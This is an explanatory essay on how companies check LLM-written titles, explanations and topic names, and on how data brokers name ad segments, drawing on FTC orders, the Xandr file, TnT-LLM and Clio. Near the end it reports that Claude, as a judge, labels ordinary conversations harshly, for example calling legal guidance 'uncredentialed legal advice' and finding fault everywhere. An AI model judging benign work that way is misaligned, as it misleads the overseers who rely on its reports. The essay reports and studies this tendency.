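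Delcluze and colleagues describe the editors' review as a check before launch, but the system produces titles daily, so customers may well see new ones that no editor has read. Reading one title per group in three languages would take about 42 hours at ten seconds each, so Deezer could do it from time to time. The same model also wrote and judged the titles, and language models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

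Apple's App Store uses a language model to write tags such as "Sleep" from developers' descriptions of their apps, according to Apple's *App Store search*. The trade publication PPC Land reports that people review the tags before Apple uses them. Developers can then remove any that do not fit, which lets someone who knows the app and cares how customers see it check the tags. But the tags apply by default, according to Apple's *Manage app tags*, so a wrong one may stay up until the developer notices it. The same source adds that removing all the tags may make an app harder to find.

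### A model that checks every explanation

Netflix has published the most detailed account of checking such text before customers see it, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a model that writes a sentence linking a recommended title to something the member has watched. One example describes a film as a "funny, heartfelt holiday romance" and compares it to *My Secret Santa*. The old genre grammar could have joined "funny", "heartfelt" and "holiday romance", but it could not have written the sentence. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that free text does not have the correctness that templates guaranteed.

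The system generated hundreds of thousands of different explanations a week. A judge model tested each one against three requirements, which Netflix keeps confidential. If an explanation failed, the judge model output a reason and the first model generated a new version, up to three times. If it still failed, Netflix dropped it. More than 75% eventually passed. The process cost a few thousand dollars a week, so cost is a weak reason for a company of this size to leave such text unchecked.

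Staff had prepared the judge with about 900 human-labelled examples. They refined its instructions by looking for wrong verdicts and for right verdicts with wrong reasons, because a wrong reason would mislead the model rewriting the text. When comparing versions, they gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones, because members would see any bad explanation that passed, while rejecting a good one would lose Netflix an opportunity.

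People then rated about 300 explanations a week, with at least three raters for each. Netflix measured how well the judge and each rater matched the majority verdict, and required

judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation.

For example, if the raters averaged 90% with a standard deviation of five points, the judge would need at least 80%. If they disagreed more, with a standard deviation of ten points, it would need only 70%. Netflix lowers the threshold intentionally, since it seems unfair to penalise the judge for cases that people also find hard. But this also makes the alarm less sensitive on harder material.

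The judge stayed within these limits throughout a five-week test on tens of millions of members, and no member escalated a complaint about the explanations' quality. The weekly sample is too small to show much about rare failures, but the raters found problems that the requirements had missed. For instance, the model compared stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures. Staff could then rewrite the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

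### Titles and explanations for one customer

Netflix wrote its explanations per show rather than per member, so many members could see the same one. A firm that writes a separate explanation for each customer has far more text to check, but each mistake reaches fewer people.

Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, used a model to write titles for its search pages, such as "breakfast essentials with milk", in advance for the 10,000 most common searches. *Improving Item Discoverability in e-Commerce Search via Related Intent Generation* (Xin, Gudla and colleagues, 2026) describes extending this to rarer searches, for which a smaller model writes titles on the spot. A judge model passed 99.5% of the titles for common searches as safe. With nine titles per search, the remaining 0.5% would be about 450 titles.

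Some of those 450 may be false alarms. Three people labelled 50 examples to test the judge, and it was stricter than they were about relevance. For example, it rejected "meal prep and portion control" for the search "glass bowl". The three people did not label safety, so Xin and colleagues offer no evidence of how well the judge identifies offensive titles.

Instacart has also tested personal titles for the rows of products on its main shopping page. Staff used to write the same headings, such as "Dairy", for every customer. In *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a model writes titles such as "Functional hydration, lower sugar" from a customer's past purchases, diet and household preferences. This title is inoffensive, but a customer could take it as a guess that they have diabetes, which makes it closer to Facebook's sensitive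 interests than to "Dairy".

The system applies business and policy rules to the titles and falls back on a standard procedure when the model's output is poor. A second, much cheaper model removes rows whose products do not match the title, and it agrees with reference labels more than 90% of the time. This is an assignment check, so it would approve an intrusive title if the products matched it. Hasani and colleagues mention people validating samples of the training data, but they do not mention anyone reading the titles that customers receive.

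YouTube Music uses a model to recommend unfamiliar artists and explain why a particular listener might like them. The model sometimes invented artists, including a "Gavin DeBardeleben" and several with convincing Cambodian names. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes removing these by matching every name to a database of real people and things. This check doesn't cover the explanations, which are free text. Safety filters discard explanations that break YouTube's rules, but an explanation can pass both checks and still be wrong.

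YouTube used a judge model instead of paying people to label the recommendations. Staff revised the recommending model's instructions in response to the judge's criticisms, and the share of sampled groups with a passing score rose from 64.8% to 74.4%. About a quarter still failed. That failure rate is tolerable if the fault is a poorly matched singer, but it doesn't measure how often the explanations are false.

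Spotify's *Inside the Archive* describes how a model wrote about 1.4 billion short reports on memorable days in users' listening for the company's 2025 year-end feature. Larger models graded a random sample of about 165,000, or one in 8,500, for accuracy, safety, tone and formatting. Even if they had found nothing offensive in the sample, by the rule of three the rate of offensive reports could still have been as high as one in 55,000, or about 25,000 reports in total.

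When the judges or human reviewers found a faulty report, Spotify staff looked beyond the sample, searching all 1.4 billion reports for similar wording and deleting the matches in bulk. Some reports gave the wrong number of newly discovered artists because a time-zone error had selected the wrong day, which the model then described accurately. Staff traced the mistake to the data, corrected it and regenerated the affected reports.

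## Audience segments sold by data brokers

Spotify's staff could trace a faulty report to its source because Spotify held the listening data and ran the model that wrote the text. But when an advertiser buys an audience segment from a data broker, one company may have collected the data, another named the segment and a third put it on sale. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining data broker*, defines a data broker as a company that gathers and sells information about people with whom it has no direct dealings.

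### From a visit to a segment

Brokers take data from public registers, court filings, surveys, loyalty schemes and phone apps, and buy it from each other. According to Rijo, the US Federal Trade Commission studied nine brokers in 2014 and found that seven supplied data to one another.

InMarket, a company in Texas, built segments from phone locations, which it collected through its own apps and through other firms' apps that contained its code. According to the FTC (2024), it compared these locations with a list of places that interest advertisers and sorted people by where they had been. It had nearly 2,000 segments, including "parents of preschoolers", "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". Some segments were predictions. The FTC's complaint, reproduced in Clym's *Company prohibited from selling precise location to settle FTC charges*, gives the example of combining a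 visit to a car dealership with purchased information about the visitor.

A broker that starts with names and postal addresses has to match them to identifiers that advertising software recognises, such as phone advertising IDs. It then lists the segment on a marketplace, where advertisers choose it by name. When somebody in the segment opens a web page, the advertiser's software recognises the ID and bids to show an ad. Advertisers can also use a segment to exclude people from an ad, according to netzpolitik.org's *EU country comparison*. Advertisers usually can't see the underlying data, so they rely mainly on the segment's name to judge what they are buying.

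Segment names are at least easy to collect. OpenRTB, a technical standard for ad auctions, identifies each segment with a short code and a name. Rijo notes that the standard requires the exchanges running the auctions to publish segment names to bidders in advance, because the codes mean nothing by themselves. A marketplace therefore has a list that somebody could read before any ad runs.

### The Xandr file

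Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher at Cracked Labs, found such a list on a public help page of Xandr, an advertising marketplace that Microsoft had bought from AT&T. He gave it to The Markup and the German news site netzpolitik.org, which both reported on it in June 2023. The file dated from May 2021 and had 651,463 rows, according to Dachwitz's *Surveillance advertising in Europe*. Each row gave the name and number of a segment and of its supplier. For example, segment 4073677, "International_EU – France Credit Level – Poor", came from the broker Lotame, supplier 422.

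Most of the segment names were mundane. Cars were the largest subject, with more than 1,000 segments for "Mercedes" alone. But The Markup also found thousands of rows on sensitive subjects, such as "Healthcare > Medications > Depression Medications", "Heavy Purchaser - Pregnancy Test Kits" and "Location Visited - Mosques". Other segments described personalities, including "Neuroticism - Easily Deflated" and "I generally get a raw deal out of life".

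Microsoft took the file down after the reporters emailed, but did not answer their questions. Oracle, whose companies supplied 36% of the segments, did not answer them either. Experian, a credit agency that also sells marketing data, told The Markup that it built its segments from "anonymized, aggregated and modeled data" and that the reporters' examples were out of date. Some companies also told netzpolitik.org that they no longer offered certain segments. The companies that replied may well be right, but they did not say who had approved the names in 2021.

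Christl concluded that Xandr had apparently not taken "even the slightest measures" to keep out the most sensitive data. The segment names support this, though a reader can't tell from them what Xandr may have rejected. A search for "depression" would have taken seconds, and one person spending ten seconds on each name could have read the whole file in about 1,800 hours, less than a year's work.

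At least one segment name, "Vyvanse ADHD Adult Target List NO COLORADO", evidently reflects concern about the law. The Markup interpreted "NO COLORADO" as an instruction not to use the segment in that state, which has a privacy law. This is a weak safeguard because it depends on the buyer reading the name and following the instruction.

### What a list of names can prove

The file is good evidence that brokers had listed segments with these names on Xandr by May 2021, but it contains much less information about the people in them. Christl (2023) explains in *The Xandr File* that the file contains descriptions of the lists, not the data itself. It gives no group sizes, so a segment might hold millions of IDs or hardly any. It also has no sales figures, and some of the names carry a note that the supplier had retired the segment.

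The figure in "650,000 ways to label people" is somewhat too high. Some rows are lists of keywords that keep ads off certain pages, such as "Safe from QAnon conspiracy theory", rather than groups of people. More than 50,000 others include the word "custom", which means that the supplier offered them only to particular clients.

The names also give little indication of how the segments were made. "Depression Medications" could contain people who bought the drugs, people who read about them, or people whom a model considers similar to buyers. A list of actual buyers would be a serious leak of medical information, while a list produced by a model might be little better than guesswork. A spokesperson for the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group to which Xandr belonged, told The Markup that segments could come from modelling, or from purchase histories with people's consent. Health segments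 therefore can't all be treated as medical records, but a buyer also can't tell which kind they are getting.

Two individual cases provide a little evidence on accuracy. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for his data and found that it placed his household in "Tough Times", an Experian segment that also appears in the Xandr file. An Experian document from 2014 described this group as older, lower-income singles, typically in inner-city apartments. Bowers is married and said that the income figures were "way off". He suspected that the software had based the label on the location of his supermarket. According to PrivacyWeb's *Microsofts Xandr verleent GDPR rechten met een slagingspercentage van 0*, a complaint by the European privacy group noyb described Xandr data that listed one person as both a man and a woman, and as both employed and unemployed.

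Two people are too few to estimate an error rate, but the second case suggests an easy way to check assignments. Suppose a marketplace has a million IDs under "man" and a million under "woman", and 200,000 appear under both. Unless people share those devices, at least 200,000 of the two million placements are wrong, or 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because this check doesn't catch anyone who appears only under the wrong label. A marketplace could run it without knowing how any broker made its segments.

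### Segments on Google's DV360

In February 2025 Wired's Dell Cameron and Dhruv Mehrotra reported on segments in Display & Video 360 (DV360), Google's tool for buying ads across many websites. The segments let advertisers reach "decision makers" in national security, the chronically ill and people with money troubles, according to Cory Doctorow's blog, Pluralistic (2025). Candid.Technology's *Google Ads expose sensitive user data US officials patients* reports that DV360 appeared to host thousands of such segments, based on an American broker's internal spreadsheet. The segments also covered judges, military personnel and employees of defence contractors.

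*Real-Time Bidding Is a Surveillance Dream*, Pixel Envy's commentary on the investigation, says that other companies uploaded these segments, which Google had not made, and that they allowed targeting Google says its policies prohibit. Like the Xandr file, a broker's spreadsheet shows what was on offer, but not who bought it. But Google, like Facebook in 2017, apparently had a suitable rule that nobody applied to the list.

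A reviewer could easily approve a segment called "decision makers". Firms that sell to other businesses often target people by job, and a maker of secure phones has a legitimate reason to reach defence officials. The danger, as with Facebook's "treason" category, is who else might buy the segment. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that foreign states could use advertising data to find out whether someone had a gambling addiction or serious money problems. A buyer who can combine a segment of security officials with one of people in financial distress gets a list of possible blackmail targets. A name check would have to consider such combinations as well as single segments.

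### Who checks the name

The broker knows how it made a segment and has a financial interest in selling it. The marketplace can read the segment names from all its suppliers, but may know nothing about how those suppliers made the segments. Each can leave the review to the other, because the broker can assume that the marketplace would refuse anything improper, and the marketplace can point to a contract in which the broker promised to obey the law.

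Brokers can likewise pass responsibility to their own suppliers. Mobilewalla, a broker in Georgia, relied on its suppliers to obtain people's consent. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), Mobilewalla typically vetted a new supplier with a questionnaire and looked at the disclosures in three to five apps, although some suppliers drew on thousands. It did not check again later. If a tenth of a supplier's apps had bad disclosures, a random sample of five would include at least one of them only 41% of the time.

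The marketplace seems the better place for the name check, because one team there can cover every supplier, of which Xandr had 93. But brokers can get past a check of names alone by choosing blander ones. A reviewer could also miss names that are already obscure, such as "HealthRankings > BPD" in the Xandr file, which probably refers to a psychiatric diagnosis. A marketplace could require brokers to state the source and method behind each segment, and refuse to list segments without them. It would still have to trust the answers or inspect a sample of them.

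Advertisers may soon read fewer segment names themselves. In September 2025 The Trade Desk, a large independent platform for buying ads, announced a service in which AI scores segments by their relevance to a campaign, according to destinationCRM's *The Trade Desk Launches Audience Unlimited* (2025). In the company's announcement, an executive said that "hundreds of thousands" of segments were available. Advertisers who let software choose among that many segments have little reason to look for offensive or intrusive ones.

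A year later, The Capitol Forum's *The Trade Desk* (2026) reported that hundreds of segments on the platform appeared to indicate potentially sensitive characteristics, including specific health conditions and political and religious views. Third parties had also uploaded these segments.

### The review that InMarket has to carry out

In 2024 the FTC announced settlements with four firms that dealt in location data: X-Mode (now Outlogic), InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. These are among the few American firms with a legal duty to review the basis of their segments. X-Mode had to set up a programme to prevent sales of sensitive location data and another to check that suppliers' apps obtain informed consent, according to Covington's *FTC announces proposed consent orders related to location data* (2024).

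InMarket's case bears most directly on categories. The law firm Perkins Coie observed that the FTC did not accuse InMarket of selling location data at all, but objected to how it used the data, including to create segments. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for InMarket, which the agency published for comment in January 2024, gives the company 90 days to set up this procedure:

1. InMarket writes down how its programme will work and puts a qualified employee in charge, who reports directly to an executive. The board receives the written programme at least once a year.
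2. Staff identify sensitive locations in every region where the company collects data. These include cancer doctors' offices, mental health clinics, places of worship, prisons, union offices, schools, shelters and protests.
3. At least every six months, they check that the list is accurate and complete. They compare the available sources of such locations, update the list and record why they chose the sources they used.
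4. The company puts policies and technical measures in place to block any product that categorises or targets people by their visits to these locations.
5. It tests those measures at least once a year and reviews the whole programme every 12 months.

InMarket must also assess each outside company that sends it location data through its code, within 30 days of an agreement and then annually. If it can't confirm that people consented, it must not use the data.

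If a phone is in a building with a cancer clinic and a café for an hour, InMarket may record a visit to the café but not to the clinic. It could then label a patient a coffee drinker, which would be inaccurate but fairly harmless.

This procedure blocks a list of places, so a broker can't get around it by renaming a segment. But it doesn't check the names themselves. InMarket could still sell a segment called "wealthy and not healthy" if it based the segment on purchases instead of clinic visits, and the rules would also allow an insulting name for people who visit discount shops. The list may also miss new places, such as a clinic that opened last month.

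The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Gravy Analytics, issued for comment in December 2024, is stricter about timing. Gravy must check its list and test its safeguards every three months. When it adds a location, it has two days to start deleting the associated data or making it non-sensitive, and normally 30 days to finish. It must also delete audience segments derived from data collected without people's express consent, unless it obtains proof of consent or makes the data and segments harmless. This goes further than Facebook's deletion of interest names.

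The FTC voted 5–0 in January 2025 to finalise its order against Gravy, and the order includes exceptions for national security and law enforcement (FTC, 2025). It also finalised the orders against InMarket and Mobilewalla. Each violation of a final order can cost a firm up to $51,744, as the FTC noted when it announced the Mobilewalla settlement. The orders do not bind the marketplaces that list the brokers' segments.

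### The dispute over sensitive categories

The Mobilewalla case divided the FTC's commissioners. Mobilewalla had sold ordinary segments such as "Music Lovers", but it had also made custom ones for pregnant women, Hispanic churchgoers and members of the LGBTQ+ community. The FTC alleged that categorising people by sensitive characteristics was unfair regardless of how Mobilewalla had obtained the data.

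Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the charges about selling precise locations and failing to verify consent, but rejected this one. He argued that a private investigator may lawfully watch a man enter a church, conclude that he is religious and sell that conclusion. He said the law governs how a firm gets its data and does not forbid conclusions because they appear on "an indeterminate naughty categories list". He thought any such list would be arbitrary and noted that attending a protest, which the FTC had called sensitive, is a public act. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak added that categorising people can benefit them, for example when a pregnant woman sees ads for prenatal care.

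Ferguson is right that people disagree about what is sensitive, as the split votes on Facebook's interests showed. But the same panel agreed unanimously on many terms, so a list limited to clear cases need not be arbitrary. The comparison with an investigator is less convincing, because following one man to church takes a person's time, whereas Mobilewalla collected more than 500 million advertising IDs with precise locations in two and a half years. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* also alleges that most people have no idea the company holds their data, which leaves them little chance to object to what it concludes about them.

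Requiring real consent, as Ferguson proposed, would probably remove many sensitive segments, but it would not lead anyone to read the names of the remaining ones.

### Newer rules in 2026

The newest order concerns Kochava, a location-data firm that the FTC sued in 2022. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in court on 4 May, requires the same quarterly checks as the Gravy order but covers fewer kinds of places. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that the FTC finalised the settlement in May.

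| | InMarket | Gravy Analytics | Kochava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the list of places | Every six months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Test the safeguards | Every year | Every three months | Every three months |
| Main ban | Categorising or targeting people by sensitive visits | Selling, sharing or using sensitive location data | Selling or sharing sensitive location data |
| Union offices and prisons on the list | Yes | Yes | No |
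| Military sites on the list | No | Yes | Yes |

The main ban on Kochava omits the word "use", which appears in the ban on Gravy, so Kochava may have some room to analyse visits to clinics for its own purposes if people have consented and it does not disclose the data. Every three months, its subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions, must also consider adding new kinds of sensitive places, but it can decide not to.

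California instead lets individuals remove themselves. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since 1 August, brokers have had to check the site at least every 45 days, and they face a fine of $200 a day for each request they fail to process. By late February the site had 242,000 sign-ups, under 1% of the state's population, and more than 575 registered brokers, according to Rijo.

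A deletion request requires no judgement about which categories are sensitive, so it avoids Ferguson's objection. But it leaves the segment on sale with everyone else still in it. It may also miss the data that matters most for advertising. Almost all the requests included a postcode and 94% a phone number, but only 10% included a mobile advertising ID. A broker that holds only advertising IDs would have trouble finding the people behind the other 90% of requests in its segments.

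## Topic lists built by language models at Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft and Anthropic have published how language models sort chatbot conversations into categories and name them, whereas advertisers can seldom find out how a data broker chose a segment's name. The companies use these categories mainly to study and publish research on how people use their chatbots, so users do not see them in the products. But the same steps could produce categories for advertisers or shoppers.

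### How TnT-LLM writes its lists

Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, describe how Microsoft sorted conversations with Bing Copilot, a search engine that users chat with. One filter first removed personal information, and another removed conversations with harmful or inappropriate content. The system then took these steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation in about 20 words, with the purpose of the list in mind.
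2. A model reads the first 200 summaries and proposes categories, each with a name and a short description.
3. It reads the next 200, looks for summaries that the categories fit badly, and revises the list. It repeats this for every batch and then reviews the quality and format of the result.
4. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, uses the finished list to label a larger sample of conversations.
5. Engineers use those labels to train a much smaller and cheaper classifier, which can label everything else.

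Microsoft ended up with a list of ten intents, such as "Fact-Based Information Seeking", and a list of 25 subjects, such as "Health and Wellness".

A bad name could enter at several of these steps. Suppose that the system receives seven conversations (invented here):

| | The user asks | The model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | how to correct an error in a hospital bill | User wants to dispute a medical bill |
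| 2 | whether a debt collector may phone them at work | User wants to stop a debt collector's calls |
| 3 | whether they still owe a debt from 15 years ago | User wants to avoid paying an old debt |
| 4 | what to cook with lentils | User wants a lentil recipe |
| 5 | how long to roast a chicken | User wants a roasting time |
| 6 | what to bake for a child with a nut allergy | User wants a nut-free recipe |
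| 7 | how to write a cover letter for a bakery | User wants help with a job application |

The third summary is slightly unfair, because the user asked only whether they owed the money. If the first batch contains conversations 1, 2, 4 and 5, the model might propose "Bills and debt" and "Cooking". The cover letter in the second batch fits neither category, so the model adds "Job applications". It may also rename "Bills and debt" to "Avoiding payment" to fit the third summary.

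The classifier would then apply "Avoiding payment" to anyone who asked about a bill, including people trying to arrange a payment plan. Someone who read only the list of categories might well approve that name, because the words are ordinary. They would have to compare the name with the conversations to see the problem.

### How Clio groups conversations before naming them

Anthropic's system instead groups similar conversations before it names anything. A model first answers a question, such as what the user wanted, about each conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and leaves out personal details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Software then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.

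A standard method called k-means then groups the answers. It starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each answer to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its answers, reassigns the answers, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

To name a group, a model reads 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should distinguish the group from its neighbours.

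The model next proposes broader categories, places the groups under them and renames each category to fit its contents. At this stage it reads only the groups' names and descriptions, not the conversations, so a mistake in a group's name can spread to the broader category above it.

Clio has two further privacy safeguards. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few user accounts. A model that Anthropic calls the auditor then scores each remaining group's name and description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (contains no identifying details). A 3 might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio drops anything that scores below 3.

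From the seven invented conversations, Clio would probably form one group about money and another about food. If the minimum group size were three, the conversation about the cover letter would be left out. The model might call the money group "Evade debt collectors and avoid paying bills".

Anthropic's instructions make such a name more likely. The company tells the model not to hesitate to describe harmful or sensitive topics, and to slightly favour broader categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This suits staff looking for misuse, which is one of Clio's purposes.

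The auditor would pass the name because it identifies nobody. Its instructions include a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5. This score is reasonable for privacy, but it shows that the auditor does not check whether a name is suitable for customers.

### What the tests measured

Most of the published tests are assignment checks.

| Test | Kind of check | Result |
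|---|---|---|
| TnT-LLM: does the category suit the purpose of the list? | Name | Raters' agreement 0.47 for intents, 0.38 for subjects |
| TnT-LLM: which of two categories fits a conversation better? | Assignment | Raters' agreement 0.48 for both lists |
| TnT-LLM: does GPT-4 choose the same main category as people? | Assignment | 65.5% for intents, 63.8% for subjects |
| Clio: does the name describe the group? | Assignment | Yes for 99% of ordinary groups, 96% of groups flagged as possibly harmful |
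| Clio: does each conversation belong in its group? | Assignment | Yes for about 97% |
| Clio: can it recover known topics? | Assignment | 94% correct for ordinary topics, 84% for harmful ones |
| Clio: does a name or description reveal private information? | Name | None found in a run on 5,000 conversations |

The agreement scores are values of kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

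κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people agree on 74% of yes-or-no questions and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.48.

Three of TnT-LLM's authors did the first two tests on 200 English conversations, without knowing which method had produced which label. In the second test, they compared the assigned category with another chosen at random from the same list. This comparison is fairly easy, because the random alternative to "Food and Nutrition" will usually be something like "Travel and Tourism", so the test is a weak check on whether the model confuses similar categories.

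In the third, harder test, people labelled 400 conversations themselves, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority label about two-thirds of the time. The people also disagreed with each other (κ was 0.55 for intents and 0.62 for subjects), so not all of the differences were GPT-4's mistakes. Many of the disagreements over intents were about whether a user wanted a fact or an explanation.

GPT-4 did much worse when it had to choose every category that applied. Its agreement with people fell to 0.27 for intents and 0.10 for subjects, while people's agreement with one another was 0.42 and 0.47. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4 applied more categories than people did. The extra categories inflate some totals in an analysis of chatbot use, but in an advertising system they would put people into segments where they don't belong.

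In English, the small classifiers generally matched people's labels about as well as GPT-4 did. They did worse in other languages, where one version chose the same intent as GPT-4 in only 62% of conversations, compared with 75% in English.

The only check on TnT-LLM's category names was for relevance. For example, "Content Creation" is relevant to a list of what users want, but "History and Culture" is not. An insulting name could easily pass this check. Microsoft had also removed harmful conversations before the tests, so the results don't show what the model would have called them.

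Clio's figures for names and groups come from human review of 5,904 assignments in 183 groups. For the test with known topics, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Random guessing would have scored 5%. Tamkin and colleagues think the score was lower on harmful topics partly because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations well.

The 94% is weaker evidence about naming than it looks, because Clio formed its own narrow groups but was given the 20 broad topics to sort them under. When it had to create the broad categories too, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Claude's invented conversations may also be easier for Claude to summarise than messages from real users.

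The privacy result depends on the auditor's accuracy. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final names and descriptions. Anthropic tested the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half with fictional private details added, and it classified 98% correctly.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) introduces another way to test such lists. It starts from taxonomies that software engineering researchers had derived from data that is now public, and its baselines are TnT-LLM and CLIMB, a system that builds lists of occupations from job advertisements. Comparing a model's list with one that people made from the same data could reveal missing categories, which none of the tests in the table would do well. For instance, TnT-LLM's model could place over 99.5% of conversations somewhere on its lists, but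 that can happen even when one very broad category takes the place of several narrower ones.

### The review before publication

Microsoft's staff lightly edited the names and descriptions of TnT-LLM's categories for clarity before GPT-4 used them to label conversations. They had tested the lists before editing them, so the results for the lists reflect what the model produced without those edits.

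Anthropic carried out a fuller review in 2026, after renaming Clio "Anthropic Insights". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for the system to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received the categories and their sizes but never saw the conversations.

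According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic's staff read every category the model had named, checking for quality, privacy and safety problems before sharing the results. They redacted or removed 1.9% of the categories for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. They shared most categories that described misuse, and withheld details only where a category explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

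The staff also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading categories. So reviewing names can sometimes reveal a fault in how the system assigned conversations, if the names look odd enough. Less obvious faults are hard to find when nobody is allowed to read the conversations.

The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the categories with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories for conversations with Claude, whose users ask for different things.

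Anthropic warned its partners that the topic names sometimes "assume the worst". Ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging may be labeled "overconfidence". The company blames the instructions about harmful topics and Claude's tendency to find fault when asked to judge a conversation. If Claude is asked what went wrong and can't answer "nothing", it will find a problem in every conversation.

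Anthropic measured the 2024 accuracy figures on questions about the topic of a conversation, and says that nobody should cite them for categories that require judging Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions.

Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the published categories. They identified none, although they linked one category to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that this result is conclusive. They found that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from synthetic medical conversations, and that auditing by a model missed major leaks.

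### Using one model to check another

Anthropic estimated in 2024 that using a model to summarise, group and name 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need about 1,700 hours. A firm therefore has little choice but to use a model for most assignment checks on this scale.

Wan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can be a "consistent and reliable evaluator", because on three of the four rating tasks it agreed with the majority of people more than the people agreed with each other. This comparison is biased in GPT-4's favor. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate person will agree with the majority of the three 74% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one member.

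The exception was the relevance of the subject categories, where GPT-4's agreement with the majority was only 0.29. This was half of the only check on names, so the evidence for using GPT-4 is weakest on what matters most to someone reviewing names.

A second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overrated every model less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. In Clio, the same version of Claude wrote the names and audited them. If it failed to detect that a phrase could identify a small company, it might write the phrase and then approve it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be related in this way.

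Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Even a different type of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster "decision model". The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training or something else, such as conventions that nobody had explained to any of the judges.

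The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each of two judges misses a share m of bad names, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two judges each miss 10% of bad names and their misses are unrelated, 10 of every 1,000 bad names will get past both and reach customers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, 55 will.

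Disagreement between models can still show people where to look for errors, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied 15 models and found two kinds of false agreement. In one, the models' answers contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without knowing the truth. In the other, both models accept a false claim and reject the true one, so their answers show no sign of the error.

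These studies tested models on tasks such as judging factual claims and preferences between answers, so the correlation for category names could be higher or lower. A firm can measure it by having people label a sample of the names its own model writes, including some that the judge has approved. A test on a general collection of bad names would miss the faults the judge shares with that model.

### Showing the names to customers

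Some advertising systems already have language models describe individual users. In *HLLM-Creator* (2025), a model reads the titles of ads a user has interacted with, describes the user's long-term and short-term interests, and helps personalise the titles of new ads. In *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026), a model receives a user's age, gender and behaviour and names up to five interests and 20 advertisers. The instructions include advertisers to choose from, but the model has to work out the interests from the user's behaviour.

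As with Instacart's personal titles, an ad title based on such a description may show the user what the model has inferred. Somebody who clicked on ads for vitamins and cots might get a title addressed to expectant mothers. HLLM-Creator instructs the model not to be too specific, which should help a little.

If Anthropic wanted to show Clio's categories to customers, its auditor would need to check whether a person might object to the name or to having it applied to them. The company would also have to remove the preference for names that describe harm. Staff should then read the whole list, since these lists are short enough that there is no good reason to leave the name check to a model alone. At ten seconds per category, one person could read Microsoft's 35 categories in about six minutes, and the 1,110 categories at three levels assumed in Anthropic's cost estimate in about three hours.

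Clio forms different groups each time it runs, even on the same data, so approval of one run's group names would not carry over to the next. Staff would have to read the new names every time, or keep the approved list and assign new conversations only to groups on it.

In a version for customers, the assignment of conversations to groups would need more work than the group names. An error rate of 3% hardly affects a chart of what a million people do with Claude, but if each of them saw one label, about 30,000 would see one that didn't fit. Clio also puts every conversation into a single group, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The customer version should be able to leave a conversation unlabelled, and users should be able to correct or remove a label.

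TnT-LLM's design is better suited to reviewing labels before customers see them, because its small classifier can only choose from the finished list. Once people have approved the 35 categories, the classifier can't assign a label outside them.

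## Summaries, headlines and suggested questions written by language models

When a phone condenses three news alerts into one line, a language model writes a new sentence to fit them, and may do so only seconds after they arrive. Microsoft's classifier, by contrast, chooses from a finished list. Models also write the reading profiles in a book app and the suggested questions under a video, each for a particular user or post and often at the moment of display.

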